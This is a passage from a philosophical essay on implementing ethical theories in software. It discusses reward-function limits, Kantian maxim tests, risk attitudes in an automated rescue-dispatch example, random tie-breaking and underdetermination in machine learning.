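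The robot could learn to be fair if it remembered at supper who had washed up at lunch. So the designer has to know that fairness matters before deciding what the robot should remember. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small artificial environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, they found tasks that no reward function could express.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found that the hypothesis holds only if preferences satisfy five axioms. Completeness requires a ranking, or indifference, between any two prospects, so it excludes goods that nobody can compare. Suppose Ann prefers a lovely day with her promise kept to a dull day with it kept, and prefers either to breaking it. Continuity requires that some gamble between the lovely day and the broken promise be exactly as good to her as the dull day. If she would never risk a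 promise for pleasure, no such gamble exists, and her preferences violate the axiom. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a designer who expresses goals as rewards has to give up both incomparable and incommensurable values.

These limits matter less if a theory only has to pick out the best plan. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any plan that always does the same thing in the same situation, some reward makes that plan the best. But learning programs often fall short of the best plan, so the reward's ranking of the other plans also matters. Skalse and Abate proved that when a program has several objectives, a single reward can reproduce the ranking of plans only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of the objectives.

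This restriction to weighted sums excludes many moral views, such as those that put one duty before all others or give priority to the worst-off. Suppose three plans give two people welfare of (5, 5), (10, 2) and (2, 10). Someone who cares most about the worst-off ranks the equal plan first. For a weighted sum with weights a and b to give the same ranking, 5a + 5b must be greater than both 10a + 2b and 2a + 10b. Adding the two conditions gives 10a + 10b > 12a + 12b, which is impossible if the weights are positive. Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who derived a similar weighted sum for combining people's utilities into a group's.

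A designer who uses a single reward therefore accepts fixed exchange rates between moral considerations. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that many such projects are implicitly committed to consequentialism or to theories that can take a consequentialist form. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that one reward function allows for only one kind of moral reason, while promises and harms seem to give people different kinds of reasons. Using several rewards avoids this but brings back Dora's problem. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that moral objectives usually lack a common scale, so the result of combining them depends on how the designer scales each one.

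These limits don't apply to all algorithms. Jeremy, for example, doesn't learn from rewards, and its makers could have had it protect the worst-off by changing a line or two of code. But a programmer who chooses a standard reward function before asking which theory the client wants has already ruled out some theories.

### Which maxim to test

A Kantian program doesn't need to add up anybody's welfare, but someone has to describe the act before the program can test it. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose deontological tests that apply to an "action plan" of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, then do A". Singh's program tests a maxim, and its verdict can depend on which circumstances the maxim includes. Suppose a man plans to lie for easy money, but only if he is called John Doe. His maxim passes, because so few people could act on it that trust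 would survive. Singh's program rejects maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, but it can't reject an irrelevant name. Singh admits this limitation and leaves later researchers to find rules for identifying morally relevant circumstances.

The wording of a maxim matters in serious cases too. A murderer named Bill knocks at your door and asks whether Sara, his intended victim, is at home. The maxim of lying to murderers seems to fail, because if everyone followed it, murderers would stop believing the answers and search the house anyway. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who describes the act as lying to a liar, since Bill is hiding his intentions and assumes you don't know them. With this description, the program proves that the lie is permissible. Korsgaard accepts that her argument doesn't cover a murderer who openly announces what he wants.

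A Kantian can reply that the user isn't free to choose how to word the maxim. A maxim is the principle a person really acts on, and John Doe would presumably tell the same lie if his name were Richard Roe. Finding the right maxim would then be part of applying the theory to the facts. But people may misjudge or misreport their motives, and the program can't check them. The designer could add a filter that removes irrelevant circumstances, but she would have to decide which ones are relevant.

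An instruction to implement Kant's Formula of Universal Law doesn't settle which details the program should remove from a maxim before testing it. Names are easy to exclude, but circumstances are harder. Suppose a father falsely promises to repay a loan, and his maxim includes the circumstance that his child needs an operation he can't afford. If such cases are rare enough, lenders would go on lending even if every parent in his position did the same, so the maxim passes. If the program removes the child's illness, the maxim describes an ordinary false promise and fails. Two Kantians may agree on all the facts about the father, including his motives, and still disagree about whether the illness is morally relevant.

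## A rescue dispatch program whose verdict depends on its coding

The two Kantians disagree about a moral question, so nobody should be surprised if their programs give the father different answers. It would be stranger if two programmers agreed about morality, applied the same theory to the same accident, and still wrote programs that send the ambulance to different places. Clayton Peterson (2024), in *Automated ethical decision, value-ladenness, and the moral prior problem*, argues that this can happen. (He works at the Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières and is not the Martin Peterson who helped to propose the designer criterion.)

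A moral prior, in his terms, is a belief or choice that comes from outside the decision procedure, that the ethical theory doesn't dictate, and that fixes the program's verdict in advance. Some are plainly about values, such as how much risk is acceptable. Others look purely technical, such as where in the code the program draws a random number. If a technical choice can decide who gets the ambulance, a programmer may keep her own values out of the program and still determine its moral advice.

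### One certain rescue or an even chance of three

*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) describes an automated rescue centre with one team and two fatal accidents. The team is certain to save one person at the first accident. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody, which averages 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 lives saved. If every life counts equally, a program that maximises the expected number of lives saved will send the team to the second accident.

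Thoma thinks that many people would choose the sure rescue even if they had time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the gamble's chance of success to 34 per cent. The gamble then saves an expected 1.02 lives, still more than the sure rescue's one, but it is very hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain.

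People who choose the sure rescue are risk averse, which means they accept a lower average result to avoid a wide spread of possible results. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with Nate and Kate, who can each book a mediocre restaurant for dinner or try a fashionable one that takes no bookings. Both would enjoy the fashionable restaurant more than twice as much, and both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table there. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one. They agree about the facts and about how good each dinner would be, and differ only in their attitudes to risk. The paper reports that most people are at least somewhat risk averse in most situations.

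Expected utility can represent some risk aversion. Someone may prefer a certain £100 to an even chance of £300 because the first £100 is worth more to her than the next £200. But this explanation doesn't suit the rescue centre, because the third person's life is worth as much as the first's. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory that allows risk aversion even so. For an option with two possible outcomes, it starts from the worse one and adds only part of the possible improvement:

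value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is p², the gamble is worth 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the sure rescue's value of 1.

So a client who orders a program to save as many lives as possible still has to specify which function to use, for example by asking for the highest *expected* number of lives saved.

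### Whom the machine stands in for

A human dispatcher will rarely face such a choice twice, but a designer whose software runs in many rescue centres may settle a hundred of them at once. If the outcomes are independent and the program has to choose the same way each time, the sure rescue saves 100 people. The gamble saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the hundred attempts succeed. Thoma says the chance of that is below 0.5 per cent (it is about 0.04 per cent) and concludes that a designer who insisted on the sure rescue would be unreasonably risk averse.

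Her other example is a self-driving car that has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing a stumbling pedestrian if it stays in its lane and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. A cautious driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

Thoma regards machines like these as proxies that decide on behalf of people, and the moral proxy problem is that it's often unclear which people. A machine might represent the individual who would otherwise have faced the choice, such as a dispatcher or a driver, or it might represent a designer or regulator who controls many machines. If it represents the individual, it should be able to act as cautiously as she would, whereas a machine that represents the designer should be risk neutral, which is how engineers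 normally build such systems.

People reasonably disagree about risk, so one can argue that designers shouldn't impose a single attitude toward it on everyone. They could let users choose, as some computer scientists propose for whole ethical theories, or adopt the most cautious attitude a reasonable person might have. Car owners also have to live with the memory of what their cars did, and Thoma thinks it would be unfair to hold an owner responsible for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cars. However, a fleet of cautious cars will almost certainly kill more people. Luck also partly determines which owners end up in dangerous situations, which is a reason to hold the manufacturer responsible instead of the unlucky few. But then companies and governments gain control over decisions that individuals used to make.

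Thoma doesn't think a machine can represent both, because somebody has to decide whether the problem is one choice or a hundred. In an earlier essay, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), she says the right answer isn't obvious and may vary with context. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly distinguish AI systems that should copy their users' attitudes to risk from tools whose developers should set or limit those attitudes. A dinner planner for Kate belongs in the first group. The rescue centre seems closer to the second, because the victims bear the risk, and a dispatcher's dislike of risk is a poor reason to let more of them die.

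However, the argument from large numbers is much weaker for the 34 per cent gamble. Over a hundred choices, that gamble saves 102 people on average but has about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. The chance of saving fewer than one person per choice falls below 0.5 per cent only after more than 33,000 choices. A designer who expects a few hundred choices could reasonably share the dispatcher's caution.

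### The point where the gamble becomes better

Clayton Peterson generalises the example to x people at the uncertain accident, a probability p of saving them all, and a sequence of n choices. He also wants the calculation to show that every option in a dilemma involves a loss, so he subtracts the people who die from the people who live. The sure rescue saves one person and loses x, for a utility of 1 − x. The gamble has a utility of x − 1 if it succeeds. If it fails, everybody dies, including the person whom the team could have saved, and the utility is −x − 1. The gamble has the higher expected utility when

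p(x − 1) + (1 − p)(−x − 1) > 1 − x.

The left side simplifies to 2px − x − 1. Adding x + 1 to both sides gives 2px > 2, and so

p > 1/x.

With three victims, the gamble is better if its chance of success is above one third. With 30 victims, a chance above 3.3 per cent is enough.

Subtracting the deaths doesn't change the result. A program that counts only survivors compares px with 1, which gives the same condition. Survivors and deaths always add up to x + 1, so subtracting deaths only doubles each score and then lowers it by x + 1.

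Clayton Peterson points out that other measures of utility also produce a minimum probability. If the sure rescue is worth u₁, a successful gamble u₂ and a failed one d₂, the gamble is better when

p > (u₁ − d₂) / (u₂ − d₂).

If u₁ stays the same while more victims widen the gap between success and failure, the minimum tends to fall.

### The bus and the underground train

A program that only maximised expected utility could just compare p with 1/x. Clayton Peterson's program also simulates 10,000 sequences of n gambles for each set of values, using random numbers to decide which rescues succeed. It counts the sequences with a lower total utility than n sure rescues. If fewer than 0.5 per cent of the sequences are worse, the program always chooses the gamble.

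He simulates the sequences because their number doubles with every choice. But only the number of successes matters here, and in a hundred choices it can take just 101 values, so the program could calculate the risk exactly.

With three victims and an even chance of success, a sequence of a hundred gambles passes the test, but no sequence passes with two victims, because p then equals 1/x and the gamble does no better on average than the sure rescue.

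The paper's more dramatic examples involve many victims and a low chance of saving them. Canada had about 150,000 road accidents with injuries a year between 2015 and 2019. If 0.05 per cent of them forced a dispatcher to choose, there would be 75 choices a year. Three countries of that size using the program for five years would face 1,125 choices (75 × 5 × 3). If the uncertain accident always involves a bus with 30 people and a 5 per cent chance of success, always choosing the bus saves fewer people than always choosing the sure rescue in only 0.34 per cent of the simulated sequences. The program therefore sends the team to the bus every time, although each attempt will probably fail and leave 31 people dead.

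An underground train in Montreal can hold 1,000 people. If each gamble has a 1 per cent chance of saving them all and there are 550 choices, a sequence falls short only if all 550 attempts fail, since a single success saves more people than 550 sure rescues. The chance of that is 0.99⁵⁵⁰, or about 0.4 per cent, and the program again chooses the gamble.

Clayton Peterson finds it counterintuitive that the program needs less confidence in a rescue when more people are in danger. But the principle seems quite ordinary, since a coastguard will search longer for a missing ferry than for a missing rowing boat. The train example is uncomfortable mainly because the chance of success is so low and the rescuers save either everybody or nobody. Real rescuers would often get some of the passengers out, which would make the gamble less risky. It would also take 550 disasters, with 550,000 passengers in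 danger, before the program could rely on long-run averages.

He compares the result to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one. But the rescue example doesn't involve creating people.

### Drawing the probability once or every time

The original example sets p at 0.5. One justification is the principle of indifference, according to which someone with no reason to expect one outcome more than another should give them equal probabilities. But a dispatcher may be unsure what the probability is, because she thinks some accidents are nearly hopeless and others fairly easy and doesn't know which kind she faces. Clayton Peterson represents this uncertainty by having the program choose p at random from an interval, such as 0 to 1.

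By this point he has left p and the 0.5 per cent threshold to the user, which he thinks makes the program neutral by the standard of Kraemer and colleagues. He also leaves the width of the interval to the user, although he considers it a question about knowledge, not ethics. The programmer still has to decide whether to code the program to draw p once for the whole sequence or to draw a new p for every choice.

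He found that these versions can give opposite verdicts. The table shows this for the case with three victims and a hundred choices. Its figures come from calculating the chances directly, not from his simulations.

| How the program sets p | Expected number saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 | Verdict under the 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 150 | 0.04% | Gamble |
| New draw from 0 to 1 for each choice | 150 | 0.04% | Gamble |
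| One draw from 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | About 1.1% | Sure rescue |
| One draw from 0.25 to 0.75 | 150 | About 17% | Sure rescue |
| One draw from 0 to 1 | 150 | About 34% | Sure rescue |

Drawing a new probability for each choice has no effect, because a rescue whose probability of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 succeeds half the time. If the program draws only once, the same probability applies to every gamble in the sequence. With a draw of 0.1, it will probably save about 30 people in a hundred gambles, and with a draw of 0.9, about 270. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be drawn, every number of successes from 0 to 100 is also equally likely. The program saves fewer than 100 people if it has 33 or fewer successes, which covers 34 of the 101 possible totals, so the risk of this is 34/101.

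More choices help only if the interval lies above 1/x. With a single draw from 0.4 to 0.6, the risk falls below 0.5 per cent by 150 choices. With a single draw from 0.25 to 0.75, it never falls much below 17 per cent, because one sixth of the interval lies below one third. The gamble can still pass for this interval if there are more victims. Clayton Peterson reports that with 20 victims, it passes once there are 15 choices. For a single draw from 0 to 1, the gamble can pass only if the accident involves at least 200 people.

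### Which bound the program draws first

The program can also choose the interval at random. Suppose it first draws a lower bound between 0 and 1, then an upper bound between the lower bound and 1, and then p between the two. The lower bound averages 0.5, the upper bound 0.75, and p 0.625. If the program instead draws the upper bound first and then a lower bound between 0 and the upper bound, the upper bound averages 0.5, the lower bound 0.25, and p 0.375.

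When Clayton Peterson drew new bounds for every choice, these versions gave the same results as fixing p at 0.625 and 0.375. The order matters most when there are two victims, because 1/x is then 0.5, which lies between those two values. A hundred gambles then save 125 people on average if the program draws the lower bound first and 75 if it draws the upper bound first, while a hundred sure rescues save 100. The programmer may have chosen the order without thinking about ethics.

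She could avoid the problem by drawing the lower bound from 0 to 0.5 and the upper bound from 0.5 to 1, which brings the average back to 0.5. He tried this too, and the results matched those for a fixed p of 0.5.

### A neutral choice with a moral result

Clayton Peterson concludes that coding choices without any ethical content can determine an ethical verdict. He expects some readers to reply that this is just ordinary value-ladenness, since Martin's view suggests that every program that implements an ethical theory is value-laden because of its purpose. Peterson is inclined to agree that the purpose makes these programs value-laden, but he thinks this doesn't explain why two programs that apply the same theory can contradict each other.

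He also considers that Kraemer and colleagues might reply that the threshold and the estimate of success involve values, while the rest only applies the theory. To address this, he leaves both choices to the user before varying the code. The verdict still changes, so he holds that the moral prior problem goes beyond the value-ladenness of algorithms.

His wider conclusion is that a machine meant to solve ethical dilemmas by itself can't fully explain its decisions, because part of the explanation lies in choices that somebody made before it started. *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence* (Peterson, 2024) separates reasons that explain how a decision came about from reasons to think it was a good one. A dispatch program could supply more of the explanation by printing "assuming that all rescues share one unknown chance of success" beside its verdict, but a supervisor would still need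 to know whether that assumption was reasonable.

He doesn't claim to have shown that ethical machines are impossible, or that every implementation of every theory has this problem. The paper examines consequentialism and expected utility, and leaves other theories to later work. He recommends using ethical software to help people make choices rather than to decide for them.

### What the threshold contributes

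In the table above, the expected number of lives saved is 150 in every row, so a program that maximised expected utility would choose the gamble each time, whether it drew p once or a hundred times. The verdicts differ only because of the extra rule that rejects a gamble with at least a 0.5 per cent chance of turning out worse. Clayton Peterson nevertheless presents the program as an implementation of expected utility.

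That rule is not part of expected utility theory, and it can conflict with the theory even when p is fixed. With three victims, an even chance of success and only ten choices, the gamble saves 15 people on average and the sure rescue saves ten. The gamble has a 17 per cent chance of saving fewer than ten, so the rule excludes it.

The conflict is even sharper in the bus case, where the sure rescue saves one person per choice. With a known 5 per cent chance of success, the gamble saves 1.5 people per choice on average, and the program accepts it over 1,125 choices. If the chance of success, p, is instead a single draw from 0 to 1, the gamble saves 15 people per choice on average, but the program rejects it because its chance of doing worse than the sure rescue over the same sequence is 38/1,126, or about 3.4 per cent.

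The 0.5 per cent threshold has little support. Thoma mentions the figure to describe how rarely a hundred gambles go wrong, and doesn't propose it as a rule. Clayton Peterson says in a note that he uses it only for illustration and that a real automated system would need a properly chosen cut-off. A threshold can also make the verdict depend on how the choices are described. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds this problem in rules that ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities. The rescue program doesn't ignore improbable outcomes in quite the same way, but its verdict depends on how its designer groups the choices. Three countries over five years have 1,125 bus decisions and a 0.34 per cent risk of doing worse, while one country in one year has 75 decisions and a 27 per cent risk. The program would send the team to the bus if its designer grouped all the decisions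 together, and to the single victim if she treated each year in each country separately, although the accidents would be the same.

This is a good example of a moral prior, since the threshold makes who lives depend on the length of a reporting period, and it's hard to see why it should. Clayton Peterson himself treats the threshold as a value-laden belief about acceptable risk. Letting the user set the threshold doesn't remove the rule from the code, and a client who ordered a program that maximises expected utility never asked for that rule.

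Someone could defend the threshold by pointing out that Thoma's case for risk neutrality also relies on near certainty. She argues that a designer who always gambles is almost certain to do better, not just that 150 is more than 100. She states that this assumes the outcomes are independent. If the rescues share an unknown chance of success between 0 and 1, the risk of doing worse by always gambling stays near one third even after a million choices. A designer could then be as cautious as a dispatcher without ignoring the long run. The simulations may therefore weaken the case for risk neutrality more than the idea that programs can be neutral.

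### Two beliefs about the same accidents

Clayton Peterson treats the two ways of drawing p as different implementations of the principle of indifference, one applying it to the outcomes and the other to the dispatcher's beliefs about p. But they also model different situations, as two gambles in a row show. If the program draws a new p from 0 to 1 each time, both rescues succeed a quarter of the time and both fail a quarter of the time. If it draws one p for both, each of these chances rises to a third. The average number of people saved is three in either case, but a single draw makes the outcomes correlated, so that after one success the chance of another is two thirds instead of one half.

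Both beliefs could be reasonable. Suppose a rescue service has bought new cutting equipment and doesn't know whether it works on modern cars. If it fails at one accident, it will probably fail at the next, so a single draw is more suitable. If success depends mostly on the weather and on which road is blocked that evening, the rescues have less in common and a new draw makes more sense. Records from other rescue services could help show which description is more accurate. Two programmers who disagree about this disagree about a matter of fact, and the designer criterion holds factual beliefs constant.

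If the program assumes that rescues share an unknown chance of success, p, it should also learn from their outcomes. Suppose it starts by treating every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After two failures and no successes, it should estimate the chance that the next attempt succeeds at one quarter, which is below the one third needed to justify the gamble with three victims. It could then switch to sure rescues, unless a few more gambles would provide valuable information. Clayton Peterson's program can't switch, because it has to choose the same option throughout the sequence. This makes a shared unknown probability look more dangerous than it would if the program could switch.

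The order in which the program draws the bounds is a different matter, because it changes the average p. With two victims, the versions disagree even if they maximise expected utility, have no threshold and face only one choice. But drawing the lower bound first means expecting 62.5 per cent of rescues to succeed, and drawing the upper bound first means expecting 37.5 per cent, so neither order expresses ignorance. If the programmer had used the same code to draw the chance of *failure*, drawing the lower bound first would have made the program pessimistic instead of optimistic. A programmer who meant to treat success and failure symmetrically could find her mistake by printing the average of a few thousand draws.

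People may die because of these mistakes. The mistakes also support Clayton Peterson's warning that a program can follow its stated theory and still give advice that depends on assumptions its users never see. But an ordinary error, such as a clerk entering three victims instead of one, would also change where the ambulance goes, and the theory doesn't determine the number of victims either. The two versions would show that the theory itself leaves the verdict to the programmer only if they used the same facts as well as the same theory.

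An earlier version of the work, *Further Thoughts on Defining f(x) for Ethical Machines* (Peterson, 2023), claims, more modestly, that technical issues with ethical consequences leave room for reasonable disagreement. That seems right, since the records may not show whether rescues are correlated, and the program has to assume something. The abstract of *Understanding the Limits of Explainable Ethical AI* (2024), which Clayton Peterson wrote with Jan Broersen, even calls the technical choices "value-laden". The argument in the paper on moral priors requires at least some of these choices to be value-neutral, because otherwise the moral prior problem would be a form of value-ladenness rather than something beyond it.

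## Whether choosing between equally valid algorithms takes an ethical commitment

Clayton Peterson's two ways of drawing a probability can send the ambulance to different places, and a rescue service with poor records may not know which one fits the accidents it handles. The programmer still has to implement one of them. If neither is a mistake, whether she can choose between them without making an ethical commitment depends partly on what it means to call two algorithms equally valid.

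Two equally valid algorithms may give the same output for every input. One version of Jeremy, the utilitarian adviser, could add up the feelings person by person, while another adds all the pleasures and then subtracts all the pains. Both versions give the same advice, so a moral reason to prefer one must concern something else, such as how much electricity the program uses or how easily other people can check it.

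Equally valid algorithms may also give different outputs that both meet the specification, as when two utilitarian robots break the same tie in different ways. Nobody could discover later that either robot had done the wrong act. But if one of the tied acts is helping Ben move, Ben will care which act the robot picks. The ethical question is therefore whether the choice left open by the client's order matters for some reason that the order omits.

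Two algorithms' outputs may also differ even when the evidence supports them equally well. Suppose two programs that predict whether prisoners will reoffend have made the same number of mistakes. One predicts that Gus, a prisoner, will reoffend, and the other predicts that he won't. Nobody can yet say which is right. A programmer who chooses either one is guessing, and Gus may stay in prison if she guesses wrong. The ethical question is how to treat people when the evidence doesn't settle their cases.

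These meanings are easy to confuse. When a company says its experts found several models equally good, it may mean only that they couldn't tell the models apart with the tests they used, but readers may think it made no difference which model the company chose.

### Picking and choosing

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. People choose when they take an option because they prefer it to the others. They pick when they are indifferent between the options and take one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, gives the example of a bowl of sweets that you believe are identical. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none, so you have a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take any particular one.

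Programmers often pick, meaning they select an option without a reason to prefer it to the others. Many machine learning programs, for example, start from random numbers, which a generator produces from a number called a seed. A programmer has a reason to enter some seed, but normally no reason to prefer 17 to 18. In *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein points out that picking is easier than choosing, and thinks that even government officials sometimes do well to pick.

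For Ullmann-Margalit, a person picks when the reasons for the options are evenly balanced, however much is at stake. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning twins may have to pick.

A programmer who picks sometimes thereby judges that the difference between the options doesn't matter. Options always differ in some way, so her indifference is a fact about her rather than about them. Even the sweets lie in different parts of the bowl, but you treat that as unimportant and nobody would argue with you. But suppose a programmer takes whichever sorting method comes first in the library, knowing that Frogsort would need less memory. She is judging that the saving isn't worth caring about. That is a value-judgment, and Oehlschlägel, who designed Frogsort for the sake of sustainability, would certainly disagree with it.

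She may not have made that judgment, though. Perhaps she never noticed the difference, and would have taken Frogsort if a colleague had mentioned it. Or she may be like the lifeguard, who thinks it matters which twin lives but has no better reason to save one than the other. A programmer can likewise think it matters a great deal which patients her program misdiagnoses, and still have no reason to prefer seed 17. So picking an option commits her at most to the view that her reasons don't favour either one, which is weaker than the view that nothing important depends on which one she picks.

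By the designer criterion, her state of mind doesn't matter, so she can't rebut the claim that her sorting program is value-laden by saying "I just picked". Oehlschlägel still has a reason to write a different sorting program.

Choosing a random seed gives the opposite result. As long as nobody knows what seeds 17 and 18 will do, no designer, whatever their moral outlook, has a reason to prefer one. The choice is therefore neutral by the designer criterion, even if a patient's diagnosis turns out to depend on it.

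The choice of seed can stop being neutral once the programmer has trained a program from each one and compared their mistakes. If she worries about missed cases, she may now have a reason to prefer one of the programs. She can keep her choice neutral by not comparing the programs, but then she has to defend not comparing them. That may be easy for a program that recommends films and hard for one that diagnoses cancer.

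*Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) lists three other things people can do when the reasons they know of don't single out an option: randomise, defer or use their judgment. A programmer who doubts whether a difference matters could defer to her client. But many programmers would rather randomise, because a random choice seems to keep everyone's values out of the decision.

### Drawing lots

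Phillips-Brown argues that a draw can't do this. He imagines an election with two Democratic candidates and four Republicans. A newspaper has room to interview only one candidate and decides to draw lots. It could draw from all six candidates, or first draw a party and then one of that party's candidates.

| | Draw by person | Draw by party |
|---|---|---|
| Each Democrat | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Each Republican | 1/6 | 1/8 |
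| Some Democrat | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Some Republican | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Drawing by person gives every candidate the same chance, but it gives the Republicans a better chance as a party. If the draw is by party, the parties have equal chances and each Democrat has a better chance than each Republican. No draw can be neutral between both candidates and parties. The paper could also draw by sex or by race, which would give the candidates different chances again.

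Tossing a coin to decide between the two draws doesn't help. Each Democrat would then have a chance of ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 1/4 = 5/24, or about 21 per cent, and each Republican a chance of 7/48, or about 15 per cent. The Democrats together would have a chance of 5/12. This would treat neither the candidates nor the parties equally, and someone would still have to decide to give each method an even chance.

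The example shows that a draw needs a list of options and that drawing lots doesn't determine what goes on the list. The rescue program had a similar problem when the order in which it drew its bounds changed the average probability. But the example doesn't show that people always disagree about the list. If each party had three candidates, both draws would give every candidate a one-in-six chance.

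It also doesn't prove that the two lists are equally good. If the candidates are still competing for their parties' nominations, the paper probably owes each of them an equal chance. But if each party has one message and several people to deliver it, a draw by party seems fairer. The paper's purpose might be enough to decide between the lists.

Whichever list the newspaper uses, the draw also stops the owner from choosing a friend to interview. Phillips-Brown can accept this, because he allows that a system may exclude one kind of value without excluding all of them. A newspaper that wants only to rule out favouritism towards particular candidates can do so by drawing names at random.

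A robot that applies utilitarianism faces the same problem as the newspaper when several acts are equally good. Suppose it has promised to help Ben and finds four acts tied for best: going to the seaside, helping him pack, helping him carry, and helping him by driving. If it picks one of the four at random, it will help Ben three times in four. If it first picks, with equal chances, whether to keep or break the promise, it will help him half the time. Utilitarianism doesn't specify how finely to divide acts, so a designer who cares about promises has a reason to list the ways of helping separately.

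A utilitarian can't object to this, because all four acts are right by her theory, but a Kantian might object to any chance of breaking the promise. So if the task is to build a robot that does what utilitarianism recommends, the random version is value-laden by the designer criterion.

### Why data never settle the answer

The robot can at least detect that its four acts tie. A program that learns from examples usually has far more possible answers, and its designers may not know most of them. MedEthEx, the medical adviser, learned from ethicists' verdicts on four of its 18 possible cases. Each of the other 14 cases had two possible verdicts, to accept the patient's refusal or to try again. That leaves 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways to complete the list, all consistent with the ethicists' four verdicts.

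Johnson builds her argument that algorithms are value-laden on gaps like this one. Any inference that goes beyond the data needs assumptions that the data don't supply, which Johnson calls "canons of inductive inference". For example, a detective who considered "just the facts", as the policeman in the television series *Dragnet* wanted to, would never name a suspect.

People who want science to be value-free can accept that it needs canons, as long as they are epistemic, meaning that they help people find the truth. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn proposed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. An engineer who relied only on these would seem to keep ethics and politics out of the algorithm. Johnson replies that nobody can separate such canons from social and political values, and takes two arguments for this from Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher of science.

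The justification argument is that people need social or political values to justify using one canon instead of another. Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories, while Longino's includes novelty, which favours theories that differ from accepted ones. Where accepted theories have helped keep women subordinate, feminists have a political reason to prefer novelty. Insisting on consistency in those cases is also political, because it means accepting things as they are.

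Engineers face similar choices. They can use a model that assumes the pattern has a particular shape, such as a straight line, or a more flexible one that can fit many shapes. An engineer can defend the straight line as simpler. Johnson thinks an engineer who has to explain why simplicity matters more than flexibility here will probably talk about what the program is for and where people will use it, and so about society.

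The constitutive argument holds that what it means to follow a canon in a particular setting depends on that setting's social features, however engineers defend the canon. On this view, the researchers who ignored women's metabolism when they tested the sleeping drug were following the canon of simplicity, because in a society that treats men as the standard human beings, the simplest theory of human beings is a theory of men. Johnson compares this with a program that uses postcodes and so in effect uses race, because people of different races live in different areas.

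Her other example is the loss function, the formula that scores how bad each of a learning program's mistakes is. Engineers want it to match the actual losses that mistakes cause. A wrong prediction can make people lose money, health or freedom, so a formula that matches those losses incorporates the values people use to measure them.

I think the sleeping drug is a weaker example than the loss function. We can criticise the researchers without any political premise, because their assumption was false and led to women getting the wrong dose. Accuracy, which is on Kuhn's list, was enough reason to reject the assumption. Johnson could answer that politics explains why nobody checked for twenty years, and she may well be right. But that would show that social values influenced what people believed, not that accuracy and social values are inseparable.

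### Filling the gap with beliefs

Sterkenburg, in the December 2025 version of his paper, accepts that data alone don't determine which conclusion to draw, but denies that values have to settle the matter. Suppose a chemist finds that one sample of a salt forms crystals of a certain shape. The sample is consistent with any number of theories about the rest of the salt. But she accepts the crystallographic principle that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form, so she concludes that other samples will have the same shape. Her conclusion goes well beyond her data, but it rests on a belief about crystals that would give someone with different values the same reason to draw it.

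Her belief also needs support, and so does whatever supports it. David Hume argued that no such chain can end in a proof that the future will resemble the past. Johnson suggests in a note that since people have to stop justifying somewhere, the decision to stop is practical and so depends on non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg replies that this assumes designers have to make such a decision. He adds that if people lack ultimate epistemic reasons for their assumptions, ethical reasons don't necessarily take their place. An ethical reason that could justify the belief about crystals would solve Hume's problem, which nobody thinks ethics can do.

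This fits the distinction between picking and choosing. Someone who runs out of epistemic reasons may turn to ethical ones, but she may have no reasons left and simply pick.

Sterkenburg makes the same reply to Dotan's argument from the no-free-lunch theorems of computer science. These theorems show that for every learning algorithm, there are possible situations in which it will probably do badly. Dotan concludes that accuracy alone can't tell us which hypothesis to accept, and that non-epistemic values are natural candidates to help. But a designer doesn't have to prepare for every possible situation. She can build in what she believes about the situation she is in, and still aim for accuracy.

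His main example is the 1989 program that learned to read handwritten digits. It received grey images, 16 pixels by 16, labelled with the correct digits, and had to find a rule for reading new ones. Its designers, Yann LeCun and colleagues, believed that a detector which finds a useful feature in one part of an image, such as the end of a stroke, will probably be useful in other parts, and that a 7 remains a 7 when shifted slightly. They built these beliefs into the program's structure, which greatly reduced the number of rules it could learn, and people who disagree about ethics can agree on both the beliefs and their effect.

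The designers also had to choose the program's random starting numbers and its mathematical functions, which their beliefs about digits didn't settle. Convenience influenced many of these choices, as it did their measure of error. Sterkenburg borrows the term "epistemically unforced" for choices like these, where the search for truth leaves more than one acceptable answer. So he agrees with Johnson that designing a real program involves judgments that aren't purely epistemic, but he bases this on how engineers work and doubts that underdetermination alone establishes it.

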